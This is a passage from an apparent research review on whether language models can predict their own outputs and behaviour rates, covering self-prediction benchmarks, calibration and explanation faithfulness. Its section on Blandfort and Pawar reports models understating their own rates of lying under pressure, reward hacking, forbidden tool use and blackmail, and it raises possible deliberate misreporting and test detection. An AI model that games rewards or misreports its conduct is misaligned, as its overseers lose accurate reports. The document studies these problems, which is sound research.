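Reasoning can also be the behaviour that a model has to predict. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues introduced a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, one of which uses ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, A and B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for every combination of a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth), a relationship, a setting and a complication. The researchers kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most about what to do. They then collected probabilities for A and B in three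 ways:

- For the target, the model reasons through the dilemma step by step and then writes its probabilities. The researchers average these over 10 runs.
- For the prediction, the model writes, without reasoning, the probabilities that it expects its "future self" to give after reasoning.
- For the direct answer, the model writes its own probabilities without reasoning.

The researchers compared both the prediction and the direct answer with the target, using KL divergence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the target than the direct answer was. The researchers take this as definitive evidence that models have access to the results of reasoning they have not yet done.

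However, GPT-5.2 was predicting the probability it would write after reasoning, not its output distribution. If all 10 reasoning runs end with the model writing 70% for A, the target is 70%, even if the model would choose A every time it had to act. The comparison therefore does not show whether the predicted or the written probability matches how often the model would choose A.

The prediction could also be closer for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The predictive prompt says that a detailed analysis is coming, which might lead the model to consider the dilemma more carefully than the direct prompt does. Since the target is a carefully reasoned answer, a more careful answer would usually be closer to it. Naphade and colleagues similarly conjecture, based on the attention patterns of a different model, that the predictive wording produces a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma.

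The predictive prompt could also simply make the model's probabilities less extreme. Suppose the reasoned answer averages 60% for A, the direct answer is 90% and the prediction is 70%. The KL divergence is 0.31 nats for the direct answer and 0.02 for the prediction, but a model that always wrote 50% would also get 0.02. The researchers selected dilemmas that divide the judges, so moderate probabilities may often be close to the target. A constant 50% would be a useful second baseline alongside the direct answer.

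To test self-knowledge more directly, the researchers compared how well each model predicted itself with how well other models predicted it. On average, models predicted themselves better (p = 0.021). If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The comparison combines the dilemmas with three other tasks: predicting a particular word of a response, identifying which prompt produced a text, and guessing a word from clues. GPT-5.2 isn't listed among the models in these experiments, so the test doesn't directly support the result for that model.

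The advantage also seems to vary by task. One row of the results appears to average the models' scores when predicting themselves. That average is 68.7% on the dilemmas, higher than the 62.5% average for the ten individual models in the table, but on identifying the prompt it is lower, at 39.1% compared with 43.4%. The best individual model on the dilemmas, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 70.3%, so it may have predicted other models better than the average model predicted itself.

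Even if a model predicted its own answers to the dilemmas clearly better than other models did, its prediction could still be just a more careful answer to the dilemma. A model that tends to favour loyalty over truth will do so in both its quick and its reasoned answers, which is the similarity problem that Song, Mahowald and Hu raised. The other models were also at a disadvantage because, unlike Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models, they had not trained on examples of the behaviour they had to predict.

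A better control would ask the model to consider the question carefully and then answer directly, without mentioning its future self. Naphade and colleagues may already have done part of this. One of the two direct prompts they print tells the model to think carefully, but it allows only the two probabilities as output. If a control prompt of this kind came as close to the target as the predictive prompt, we could explain the result without assuming that the model has any information about itself.

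### Percentages that describe other people

A mismatch between the percentages a model states and its own probabilities is a failure of self-report only if the percentages are about the model. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compare the percentages that models write for each option of a survey question with the log-probabilities of the option letters. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the two methods disagreed on the most likely answer 37% of the time, averaged over three open models. The researchers say that what models know does not match how they behave.

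The prompts show that the percentages and the log-probabilities measure different things. For the percentages, the researchers asked for the distribution of answers from a group, such as Democrats or people from Mongolia, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". For the log-probabilities, they asked the model to choose one option as a member of that group. In another condition, they removed the group's name, but the percentages were still supposed to describe human answers. A model that writes 40% for "Very important" is therefore estimating that 40% of people would choose that option, and this estimate could be correct even if the model's own probability for the option were 5%.

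The results are still useful as a warning about what a model might do when asked about itself. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured how spread out each distribution was with normalized entropy, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if every option is equally likely. These are the averages on the World Values Survey without a named group:

| Model | Log-probabilities | Stated percentages |
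|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The average for human answers was 0.77. The models' descriptions of people were slightly too even, while their own choices were much more concentrated. If a model answered "How likely are you to choose each option?" by describing people in general, its self-report would be far too even. A researcher could test this by asking the same survey questions about the model and about people. If the stated percentages are the same, the model is probably describing people in both cases.

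Changing the sampling temperature would not remove the disagreement about the most likely answer, because temperature doesn't change the order of the options. The researchers instead mixed the two distributions with a learned weight. Across six models and three other datasets, this increased agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the average total variation distance from human opinion also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. Agreement improved because the researchers added the log-probabilities directly, so the result doesn't show that a model could have stated them itself.

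### Confidence compared with repeated answers

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prompts a model to reason, propose fewer than five answers and assign them probabilities that add up to one, with "None of the above" always included. This is the right form for describing an output distribution, but the evaluation compares the answers with the correct one instead of the model's output probabilities, so it does not measure self-calibration.

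A different approach does compare a model's language with its repeated answers. *MetaFaith* (2025), which adapts a 2024 measure by Yona and colleagues, splits a response into assertions and rates how decisively the model expresses each one. For example, "possibly born in 1961" is less decisive than "born in 1961". The model's confidence in an assertion comes from repeated samples. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines it as the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the assertion. The score for a response with $N$ assertions is

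$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n|$$

A score of 1 means that the certainty expressed in every assertion exactly matches the consistency of the model's samples. Researchers average the score evenly across confidence levels so that the many high-confidence answers don't dominate it. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

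Two simple strategies show how low this is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its score on each assertion equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across evenly spaced levels. If it expresses every assertion with a decisiveness of 0.5, its average error is 0.25 and its score is 0.75. A model that hedged everything equally would therefore score above the typical range without indicating which answers vary. Models may still have this information, since they were writing ordinary answers and were not asked how consistent those answers would be.

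### Missing information or trouble expressing it

A model's stated reports alone cannot show whether it lacks information about its output distribution or has that information but fails to turn it into a number.

One can study this step by giving a model a number, having it choose a phrase such as "unlikely", and later asking it to convert the phrase back into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) identifies two reasons the numbers may differ. The model's two conversions may be inconsistent, or the model may use only a small set of numbers, which makes some error unavoidable. For example, suppose a model only writes 10%, 50% or 90%, and its true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even if it always chose the closest figure, its reports would be wrong by an average of 9 percentage points.

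The models in *SelfReflect* wrote much better summaries when their sampled answers were in the prompt, so difficulty with writing can't explain most of their failure. Without those answers, they lacked either information about the distribution or a way to use it while writing a description. This argument is weaker for percentages. Counting 14 out of 20 answers and writing 70% is easier than converting an internal signal into a number, so a model could do the first and still fail at the second.

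Models fail at some self-predictions even when these require no numbers. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, give the correct answer and explain why they might fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. The researchers conclude that the models have mistaken beliefs about their limitations. But the task is close to self-defeating, because a model that can supply the correct answer to a factual question will usually get it right. A model could still succeed by choosing a problem that it can solve only by writing out its working, but it would have to know that the test would not allow this.

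Researchers could test whether a model lacks information about its answer distribution or only states it badly by collecting implicit and stated reports on the same prompts. If repeated one-letter replies matched the model's behaviour and its written percentages did not, the problem would be in how the model writes percentages. Researchers could also look for a consistent error in the percentages. If a model wrote 60% whenever the true probability was 80%, and 40% whenever it was 20%, they could learn this pattern on half of the prompts and use it to correct the reports on the other half. If the model instead wrote 60% for both kinds of prompt, no correction would be possible because the reports would not distinguish between them.

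## Predicted rates and responses to changed prompts

A developer is more likely to ask a model how often it would lie under pressure than what the second character of its answer would be. The first question is about a rate, which is calculated over the model's answers to many prompts. A related question is whether changing one prompt would change the model's answer. In most experiments on both kinds of question, models predicted their own behavior no better than other models could, though in two studies they had a small or partial advantage.

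Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted rates on nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with it set to low.

Seven of the evaluations measure demographic bias in decisions such as loan approvals, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to user pushback, reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong to earn more points), use of a forbidden tool, lying under pressure, and harmful choices such as blackmail in staged scenarios. In the other two, the model acts as an airline customer-service agent, and the researchers count how often it breaks company policy or passes the customer to a human.

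### The pushback example

For the pushback evaluation, the researchers gave each model 20 multiple-choice questions in each exam subject and measured how many of its correct answers it abandoned when a user insisted on a different option. They tried to predict these rates in several ways, including:

1. They described the situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
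2. They asked the same question about a capable AI assistant instead of "you".
3. They showed the model each exact question and pushback message, asked for a prediction about that item, and averaged the predictions for each subject.
4. They asked the model nothing and used the average measured rate of the other models.

Llama 3.3 70B put its own rate at 0% for every subject, and it also answered 0% for a capable AI assistant in the example that Blandfort and Pawar print. With the exact items, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. The other models' average rate had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's measured rates, making it a better predictor of where Llama would give way than Llama's own predictions.

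This comparison favours the fourth method, which uses measurements of real behaviour in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the other models' average to measure how much behaviour the models share, not as a score that self-reports must beat. Their main controls compare one prediction with another.

### Asking about AI agents in general

If a model has useful information about itself, it should predict its own rates better when the question is about "you" than when it is about "capable AI agents in general". These are the average correlations across models and evaluations:

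| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Predictions from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In the first and third rows, the last column shows the average of the other models' predictions about themselves. In the second row, it shows the score of Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record of the model's behaviour.

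Giving more information improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. With the exact items, the difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage from asking the model about itself is probably small. Predictions made with the exact items typically reached only about a quarter of the noise ceiling, so measurement noise is not the main reason for the low scores.

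The 0.35 figure is weaker evidence against self-report than it looks, because averaging many predictions cancels some of their random errors, and each model's own prediction is not averaged. Without averaging, the correlations are 0.27 for a model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models' behaviour, which is the self-advantage of 0.02 mentioned earlier.

Claude Sonnet 4 might also have done well with the records because it is better at analysis than some of the models it was predicting. Blandfort and Pawar checked this on their development data by having six models read both their own records and one another's. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's, so reading their own records gave the models no advantage.

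A harder objection is that a model may work out its own answer even when the question is about AI agents in general. Replies to the two questions would then be equally good because they draw on the same information about the model. Blandfort and Pawar partly addressed this by removing "you" from the question and the surrounding description. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.37 for the model itself and 0.38 for AI agents. But the prompt still contained the test items, which a model could answer internally.

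Another of Blandfort and Pawar's results suggests that models use information about themselves even when asked about another model. They showed models exact exam questions and asked each to predict a named model's accuracy. The predictions fitted the predictor's own accuracy better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar accept that this is a kind of privileged information, though the model uses it whoever the question is about. The self-advantage on exam questions almost disappeared in the final test data. The generic-agent control therefore shows that the word "you" adds nothing to the ranking, but it can't rule out that models use information about themselves in both replies.

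### How much there was to predict

Self-knowledge can only help with behaviour that differs between models. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, a prediction about AI in general will be as good as one about a particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.97 for breaking airline policy.

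The failure to predict exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The airline evaluation had plenty to predict, but it had only seven test conditions. Even when given the exact items, a model saw only the start of a long interaction, so it might fail to forecast the rest even if it had information about its own tendencies.

Demographic bias is probably the most informative case. About three-quarters of the reliable variation was specific to one model, and the model had access to everything that determined its decision. The correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about the model or about AI agents in general.

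The researchers also measured how well self-reports predicted a model's behaviour after controlling for the other models' average behaviour. This partial correlation was 0.04 when models worked from a description, with an interval that included zero. It was 0.12 when they worked from the exact items, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20, and most of it came from demographic bias and pushback. Some of this small correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from details of the items that affect AI models generally and that this group's average misses.

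### Understating harmful behaviour

Asking about "you" did change the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted slightly higher rates for themselves than for AI agents. This pattern looks like self-flattery, not just a preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis after seeing the test results, so they present it as descriptive.

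A flattering gap is not always an error. These are the average differences between predicted and measured rates when models had only a description:

| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool use | −42 points | −35 points |
| Lying under pressure | −34 points | −19 points |
| Pushback | −8 points | +5 points |
| Reward hacking | −2 points | +31 points |

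On reward hacking, the rates that models predicted for themselves were almost right on average, but the rates they predicted for AI agents were much higher than the models' own actual rates. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the average absolute error was 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. Asking about AI agents therefore replaced some underestimates with overestimates and did not make the predictions more accurate on average.

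The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. "In how many of 100 cases would you do this?" can sound like a request for a policy, and a model that replies "0" may be stating a rule instead of estimating a frequency. When only the subject of the question changed, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. Making the behaviour sound worse also lowered the estimates. A small Gemini model estimated its average rate of reward hacking at 75% when given only the basic description, and at zero when the researchers spelled out that this meant picking wrong answers for points.

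Consistent bias in predicted rates is a different problem from a near-zero correlation with the actual rates. If a model understates every rate by the same amount, a reader who knows about the bias can correct it. A constant correction doesn't help if the predictions contain no information about which conditions have higher rates, even if their average is correct.

When models reported from a description, their ranking was poor and they understated their rates. Showing them the exact items improved the ranking and cut the average understatement from 19 points to 9. Asking about AI agents while showing those items reduced the understatement further, to 2 points, without clearly improving the ranking. Correcting a model's tendency to flatter itself would therefore not be enough to make its self-reports informative.

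### Scale and the study's limits

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in newer and larger models. They compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on four text evaluations, because some frontier models hardly ever misbehaved in the agentic tests. The correlation for self-reports from a description was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, but the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, was too wide to rule out a useful gain. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports, but the correlation of 0.48 was not statistically significant.

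Reasoning improved the predictions of two of the three frontier models when they saw the exact items. It also improved their predictions when the question was about AI agents, so the gain probably came from reading the items more carefully.

The researchers could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They tried a method from opinion surveys, in which a model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, without having to identify which ones, but this recovered no useful signal. They also could not tell whether a model had detected that it was being tested, which might have made its measured behaviour unusually good. Three of the 13 predictions they had made before looking at the test data did not hold, including that any self-advantage would be concentrated in forbidden tool use and exam accuracy.

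### Training changes what the model has to predict

A model could learn its rates from a record of its past behaviour, but finetuning on the record can also change the behaviour. The target then moves while the model is learning to hit it. Here is an invented example for the pushback test:

| | History | Law | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before training | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Self-report after training | 40% | 20% | 10% |
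| Behaviour after training | 25% | 35% | 10% |

The model has learned the record of its old behaviour perfectly. Its report has a correlation of 1 with that behaviour and no error, but a correlation of 0.43 with its new behaviour and an average error of 10 points. Training again on a record of the new behaviour might change the behaviour again. The process ends only when a round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged, which is why Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

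They tested it by finetuning four models to report their own rates of answering "yes" to groups of questions. They then looked at each model's tendency to favour "yes", which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. After training, they measured this tendency again on 40 categories kept out of the training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured tendencies:

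| Model | Before training | Trained model, new behaviour | Trained model, old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Qwen shows the moving-target problem, since its reports matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama's reports also partly describe its behaviour before training, but their figures indicate the opposite. Llama's behaviour changed the most of the four, and its reports changed with it, much as GPT-4o's did when Binder and colleagues altered its behaviour.

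Training can also raise a score by making a model more typical. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its measured demographic bias rose by 0.22. The correlation between the other models' average and Llama's bias also rose, by 0.13, even though that average includes no data from Llama, so only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-prediction.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on 30,000 questions about properties of single replies, following Binder and colleagues. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on categories it had not trained on, and three newer models improved too. But the correlation between Llama's self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can therefore get much better at predicting its reply to a given prompt while remaining poor at describing how it behaves across many situations.

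Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour. To keep that behaviour stable during training, they penalised the model when its ordinary replies drifted from those of the original model. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its predictions did not improve. At least in that experiment, drift does not seem to have been what limited its predictions.

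### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Blandfort and Pawar compared predicted frequencies with measured ones. The experiments on changed prompts mostly score yes-or-no predictions, so they don't show whether a model can predict that a change would raise the chance of an answer from 40% to 60%.

In one of these experiments, the "Are you sure?" test by Binder and colleagues, Llama 70B learned something true about itself, but GPT-4o learned the same thing about Llama just as well from the same records.

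Karvonen and colleagues studied a much wider range of changes. An investigating model looked for surprising behaviour in a target model's replies, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

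The researchers turned each investigation into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they excluded claims that fell in between.

The models answered after seeing the original prompt and their own reply, which is easier than answering a hypothetical question about a reply they haven't seen. An outside model can read the same text, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so without any training on the target's behaviour. On new investigations, the trained models ranked true claims above false ones about as well as Opus did.

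Ranking and level came apart here too. In one test, a user added an opinion to a moral question, and the model had to say whether removing the opinion would change its answer:

| Model | Said "yes" when the answer would change | Said "yes" when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% |

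After training, the larger model still said "no" to almost everything, so it was right only slightly more than half the time. Karvonen and colleagues note that its ranking of the cases would have allowed much higher accuracy. A lower threshold for saying "yes" could therefore have made it more accurate without any new information.

Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were the two small models that showed no self-advantage in this study. The researchers trained each on nearly 24,000 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number of claims about the other.

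According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues had found the opposite in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They tested the same pair of models on a narrower question, whether removing a planted hint would change an answer, and the self-trained models had an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in tests with hints. Or a model may have to learn what usually changes the target's behaviour before it can benefit from information about itself, and this learning takes far more examples when the edits are varied. Repeating the broader experiment with more training data could distinguish these explanations, because only the second predicts that a self-advantage would eventually appear.

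### Explanations that help another model predict

A model's explanation of one answer can also contain information about how it would answer a changed prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this with seven datasets of two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model makes a decision and explains it. A second model then predicts the first model's decision on a similar case that differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the score is

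$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%. Explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced gains of 11% to 37%.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

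Part of the prediction error comes from randomness in the models' decisions. The researchers drew only one answer per case, so even the best possible guess is sometimes wrong. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations, so randomness does not explain most of the shortfall.

The evidence for privileged access comes from replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The original explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The effect on accuracy is smaller. If predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the original explanations would increase accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.3 points more than the replacements.

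Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results from explanations of odd behaviour in open-ended replies. Untrained models' explanations did not help other models predict the effects of prompt edits. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference. A decision about a patient depends on a short list of stated details, while almost anything in a long prompt can cause a strange reply.

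The two studies also differed in how much their outside models had learned about the target. Karvonen and colleagues' cross-trained models had learned from thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. The outside model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had no such training, and it explained its own reasons for a decision that happened to match the target's. If one model diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age and another because of chest pain, the second model's explanation would be a poor guide to the first model's next decision. The self-advantage is evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them. A cross-trained model might write equally useful explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

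## What internal process could produce a match

A model's reports match its behaviour if the probability it gives to each property equals the total probability of the answers with that property. In the animal example, the model must give "a" a probability of 70% because "cat" has 60% and "bat" has 10%. A model that replies with a single letter has to do this in one forward pass. The network needs some information about how likely it is to answer with each animal, a way to get from each animal to its second letter, and a way to combine the animals that share a letter.

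The network can't do this by picking an animal at random internally, because a forward pass contains no randomness. Apart from rounding differences, the same question produces the same scores every time, and the only random step is when the program draws a token. If a model is asked the same question 20 times and answers "a" 14 times and "e" six times, the split comes from the scores it gives the two letters each time.

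### Four candidate processes

At least four processes could produce those scores. The comparison below is an analysis of what each would imply, not an experimental finding.

In single-answer simulation, the network works out one answer, presumably the most likely one, and takes the letter from it. If the answer is "cat", the report is close to 100% "a" every time and leaves out "e". A binned score can hide this error. Suppose "a" has a probability of 70% and "e" 30% on ten different prompts, and the network mistakenly picks an "e" animal for three of them and an "a" animal for the other seven. The average report for "a" in that bin is 70%, which gives a perfect MAD even though every report is 100% or 0%. The average total variation distance, though, would be 0.42.

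In a weighted mixture, the network represents several animals at once, each in proportion to its probability, and converts them all to letters. This gives exactly 70% and 30%. The addition is difficult because a network's final scores are on a logarithmic scale. The score for "a" has to be ln(0.6 + 0.1), and adding the separate scores for "cat" and "bat" does not produce that. A network could get close by using only the most likely animal for each letter, which would give "a" a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%.

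The "uncertain favourite" process is the imperfect learning discussed earlier. The network's target is only its most likely answer, but it is uncertain which answer that is, so it splits its probability among the leading candidates.

The last possibility is that the model relies on a general picture of how language models, or people, usually continue such lists. Reports produced this way can look sensible and include several alternatives, but they would fit other models about as well as the one making them, as Blandfort and Pawar found for predicted rates. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B poorly, so a general picture is unlikely to explain Llama's calibration on animal lists.

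None of these processes can be running without errors. After self-prediction training, Llama correctly named the second character of its own temperature-zero answer only 47.6% of the time. An exact simulation would nearly always be right. An exact mixture would be too, because the most likely answer usually contains the most likely second character. The two results come from different questions, since the 47.6% covers several kinds of prompt and the calibration test covered only animal lists. Still, the real process probably uses rough information about the model's answers.

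### How uncertainty can imitate probabilities

Rough information makes the uncertain favourite a more serious candidate than it first appears. Suppose there are only two possible answers, "cat" and "bear", and let $\Delta$ be the gap between their log-probabilities. At temperature 1, the model outputs "cat" with probability

$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Now suppose that, when the network reads the hypothetical question, it picks up this gap only with an error that varies from prompt to prompt. It works from $g = \Delta + \varepsilon$ instead of $\Delta$. Its training labels show only which animal was likelier, so the reply that earns the best training score is the chance that $\Delta$ is above zero. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread $s$, and gaps of every size are equally common to begin with, that chance is

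$$q(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/s}}$$

The two formulas have the same shape, although the first is the probability of saying "cat" and the second is the probability that "cat" is the favourite. The table gives the average report over many prompts on which the likelier answer has the same true probability:

| Spread of the error | Behaviour 60% | Behaviour 70% | Behaviour 80% | Behaviour 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
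| 0.2 | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 69% | 79% | 90% |
| 2 | 53% | 57% | 61% | 68% |

With a spread of 0.7, the average report is within one percentage point of the behaviour in every column, even though the network was only guessing its most likely answer and its training labels contained no probabilities. Reports on individual prompts would still be wrong, but those errors cancel when averaged within a bin.

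Training does not specifically push the spread towards 0.7. Training on the labels rewards smaller errors, so a model that learned more about its own answers would move towards the top row, and its reports would become too extreme. Good calibration by this route is therefore partly luck, but the spread doesn't have to be exactly 0.7. For a behaviour that occurs 70% of the time, any spread between 0.5 and 1 gives an average report between 64% and 76%.

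The same reasoning applies with more than two candidates, so the calibration of the second and third most likely answers does not rule out this explanation. Information about the model itself is still needed, since $g$ has to reflect the model's own preferences. The example shows only that a network can produce graded reports without representing its output probabilities as probabilities.

### Self-simulation and long answers

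Binder and colleagues speculate that self-simulation produces their results. In their example, a model is asked to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and then asked for the second character of its response. At some layer, the network would arrive at "Fuji", the word it would have output, and some layers later it would extract the "u". This requires two reasoning steps in one forward pass, which other research has found difficult for models that can't write out intermediate steps.

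Because the reports were calibrated, Binder and colleagues suggest that the network might simulate the distribution of its possible answers rather than only the most likely one. They extend this idea to questions about what the network knows. If it internally gives one answer a probability of 80%, it could report "I'm 80% confident I know the answer".

The models' failures on longer responses are consistent with this proposal, since a network has only a fixed number of layers in which to simulate its output. Even the second word of a response is much harder than the first, because its probability depends on every way the response could begin:

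$$P(w_2) = \sum_{w_1} P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)$$

If there are ten plausible first words, the network has to follow ten branches at once to compute the full mixture. If it has too few layers to do this, one would expect accuracy to drop sharply after the first word, as it does.

However, self-simulation isn't the only process that predicts these failures. A network that guesses its most likely answer also needs information about that answer, so it will fail if nothing in the network has determined the answer yet. A general picture predicts failure too, because it should do about as well as always giving the most common response, the baseline the models failed to beat.

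The film-review question is more informative. The prompt gave the title and director of a drama and asked for a review expressing strong approval or strong disapproval, so the models had to predict a single choice between two options. A model could in principle make that choice before writing the first word. The models' failure to predict it suggests that they either chose only as they wrote or could not access the choice when they answered the hypothetical question.

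Researchers could separate length from difficulty by adding a fixed opening to the response. Suppose a model has to begin with "After some thought, the next animal in this list is" and then name the animal. If its choice of animals stays the same, the answer comes about ten words later but is no harder to guess. A network that simulates its output word by word should then fail to report the animal's second letter, while one that computes the animal directly should do as well as before.

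### Calibration to the truth as a sign of self-prediction

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why some language models' answers are calibrated to the truth when nobody trained them to be. This is different from a match between self-reports and output probabilities, but the explanation requires the models to be able to predict their own answers, which is a reason they might have information about their own answer distributions.

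The analysis starts by grouping answers by meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of its strings. The probability of a behaviour property is calculated the same way, and the mathematics allows any grouping, including by an answer's second letter. A model's confidence on a question is the probability of its largest group. The model is calibrated if the largest group is correct as often as that confidence implies, for example on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

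The argument then has three steps, with different levels of support.

The first is a theorem. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could improve by making every answer in its largest group less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. It would multiply the probability of each of those answers by $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ depends only on the confidence, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. A multiplier of about 0.64 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%. The average training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text, then falls from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the part this adjustment affects. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They also prove a version for approximately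 calibrated models.

The next step is to assume that a base model, trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant, has no easy improvements left. If a simple adjustment would have reduced the loss, training would already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible and cite an earlier theorem that supports a weaker version, but they don't prove it for language models.

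The last step concerns which adjustments are easy, and self-prediction enters here. The adjustment applies to whole answers, but the model writes one token at a time, so it has to change its first token before the answer exists. Working through the definition gives the rule for each next token $z_i$:

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\big]$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the answer will fall in the largest group if the model writes $z_i$ next. For the capital of France, suppose the first token "Paris" always leads to a Paris answer, "The" leads to one 70% of the time, and "Rome" never does. With a multiplier of 0.64, the weight of "Paris" falls to 0.64 of its old value and the weight of "The" to 0.75, while "Rome" keeps its full weight. The model can make these changes only if it has information about which answer a sentence starting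 with "The" is likely to give.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these probabilities are available, a small circuit can compute the adjusted model from the original one. The proof shows that a network could represent this circuit but doesn't show that training would find it, so the link from self-prediction to easy adjustments remains partly conjecture.

From these steps, they conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed among the groups. The model doesn't have to know which answer is correct, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key, even though calibration itself is about correct answers.

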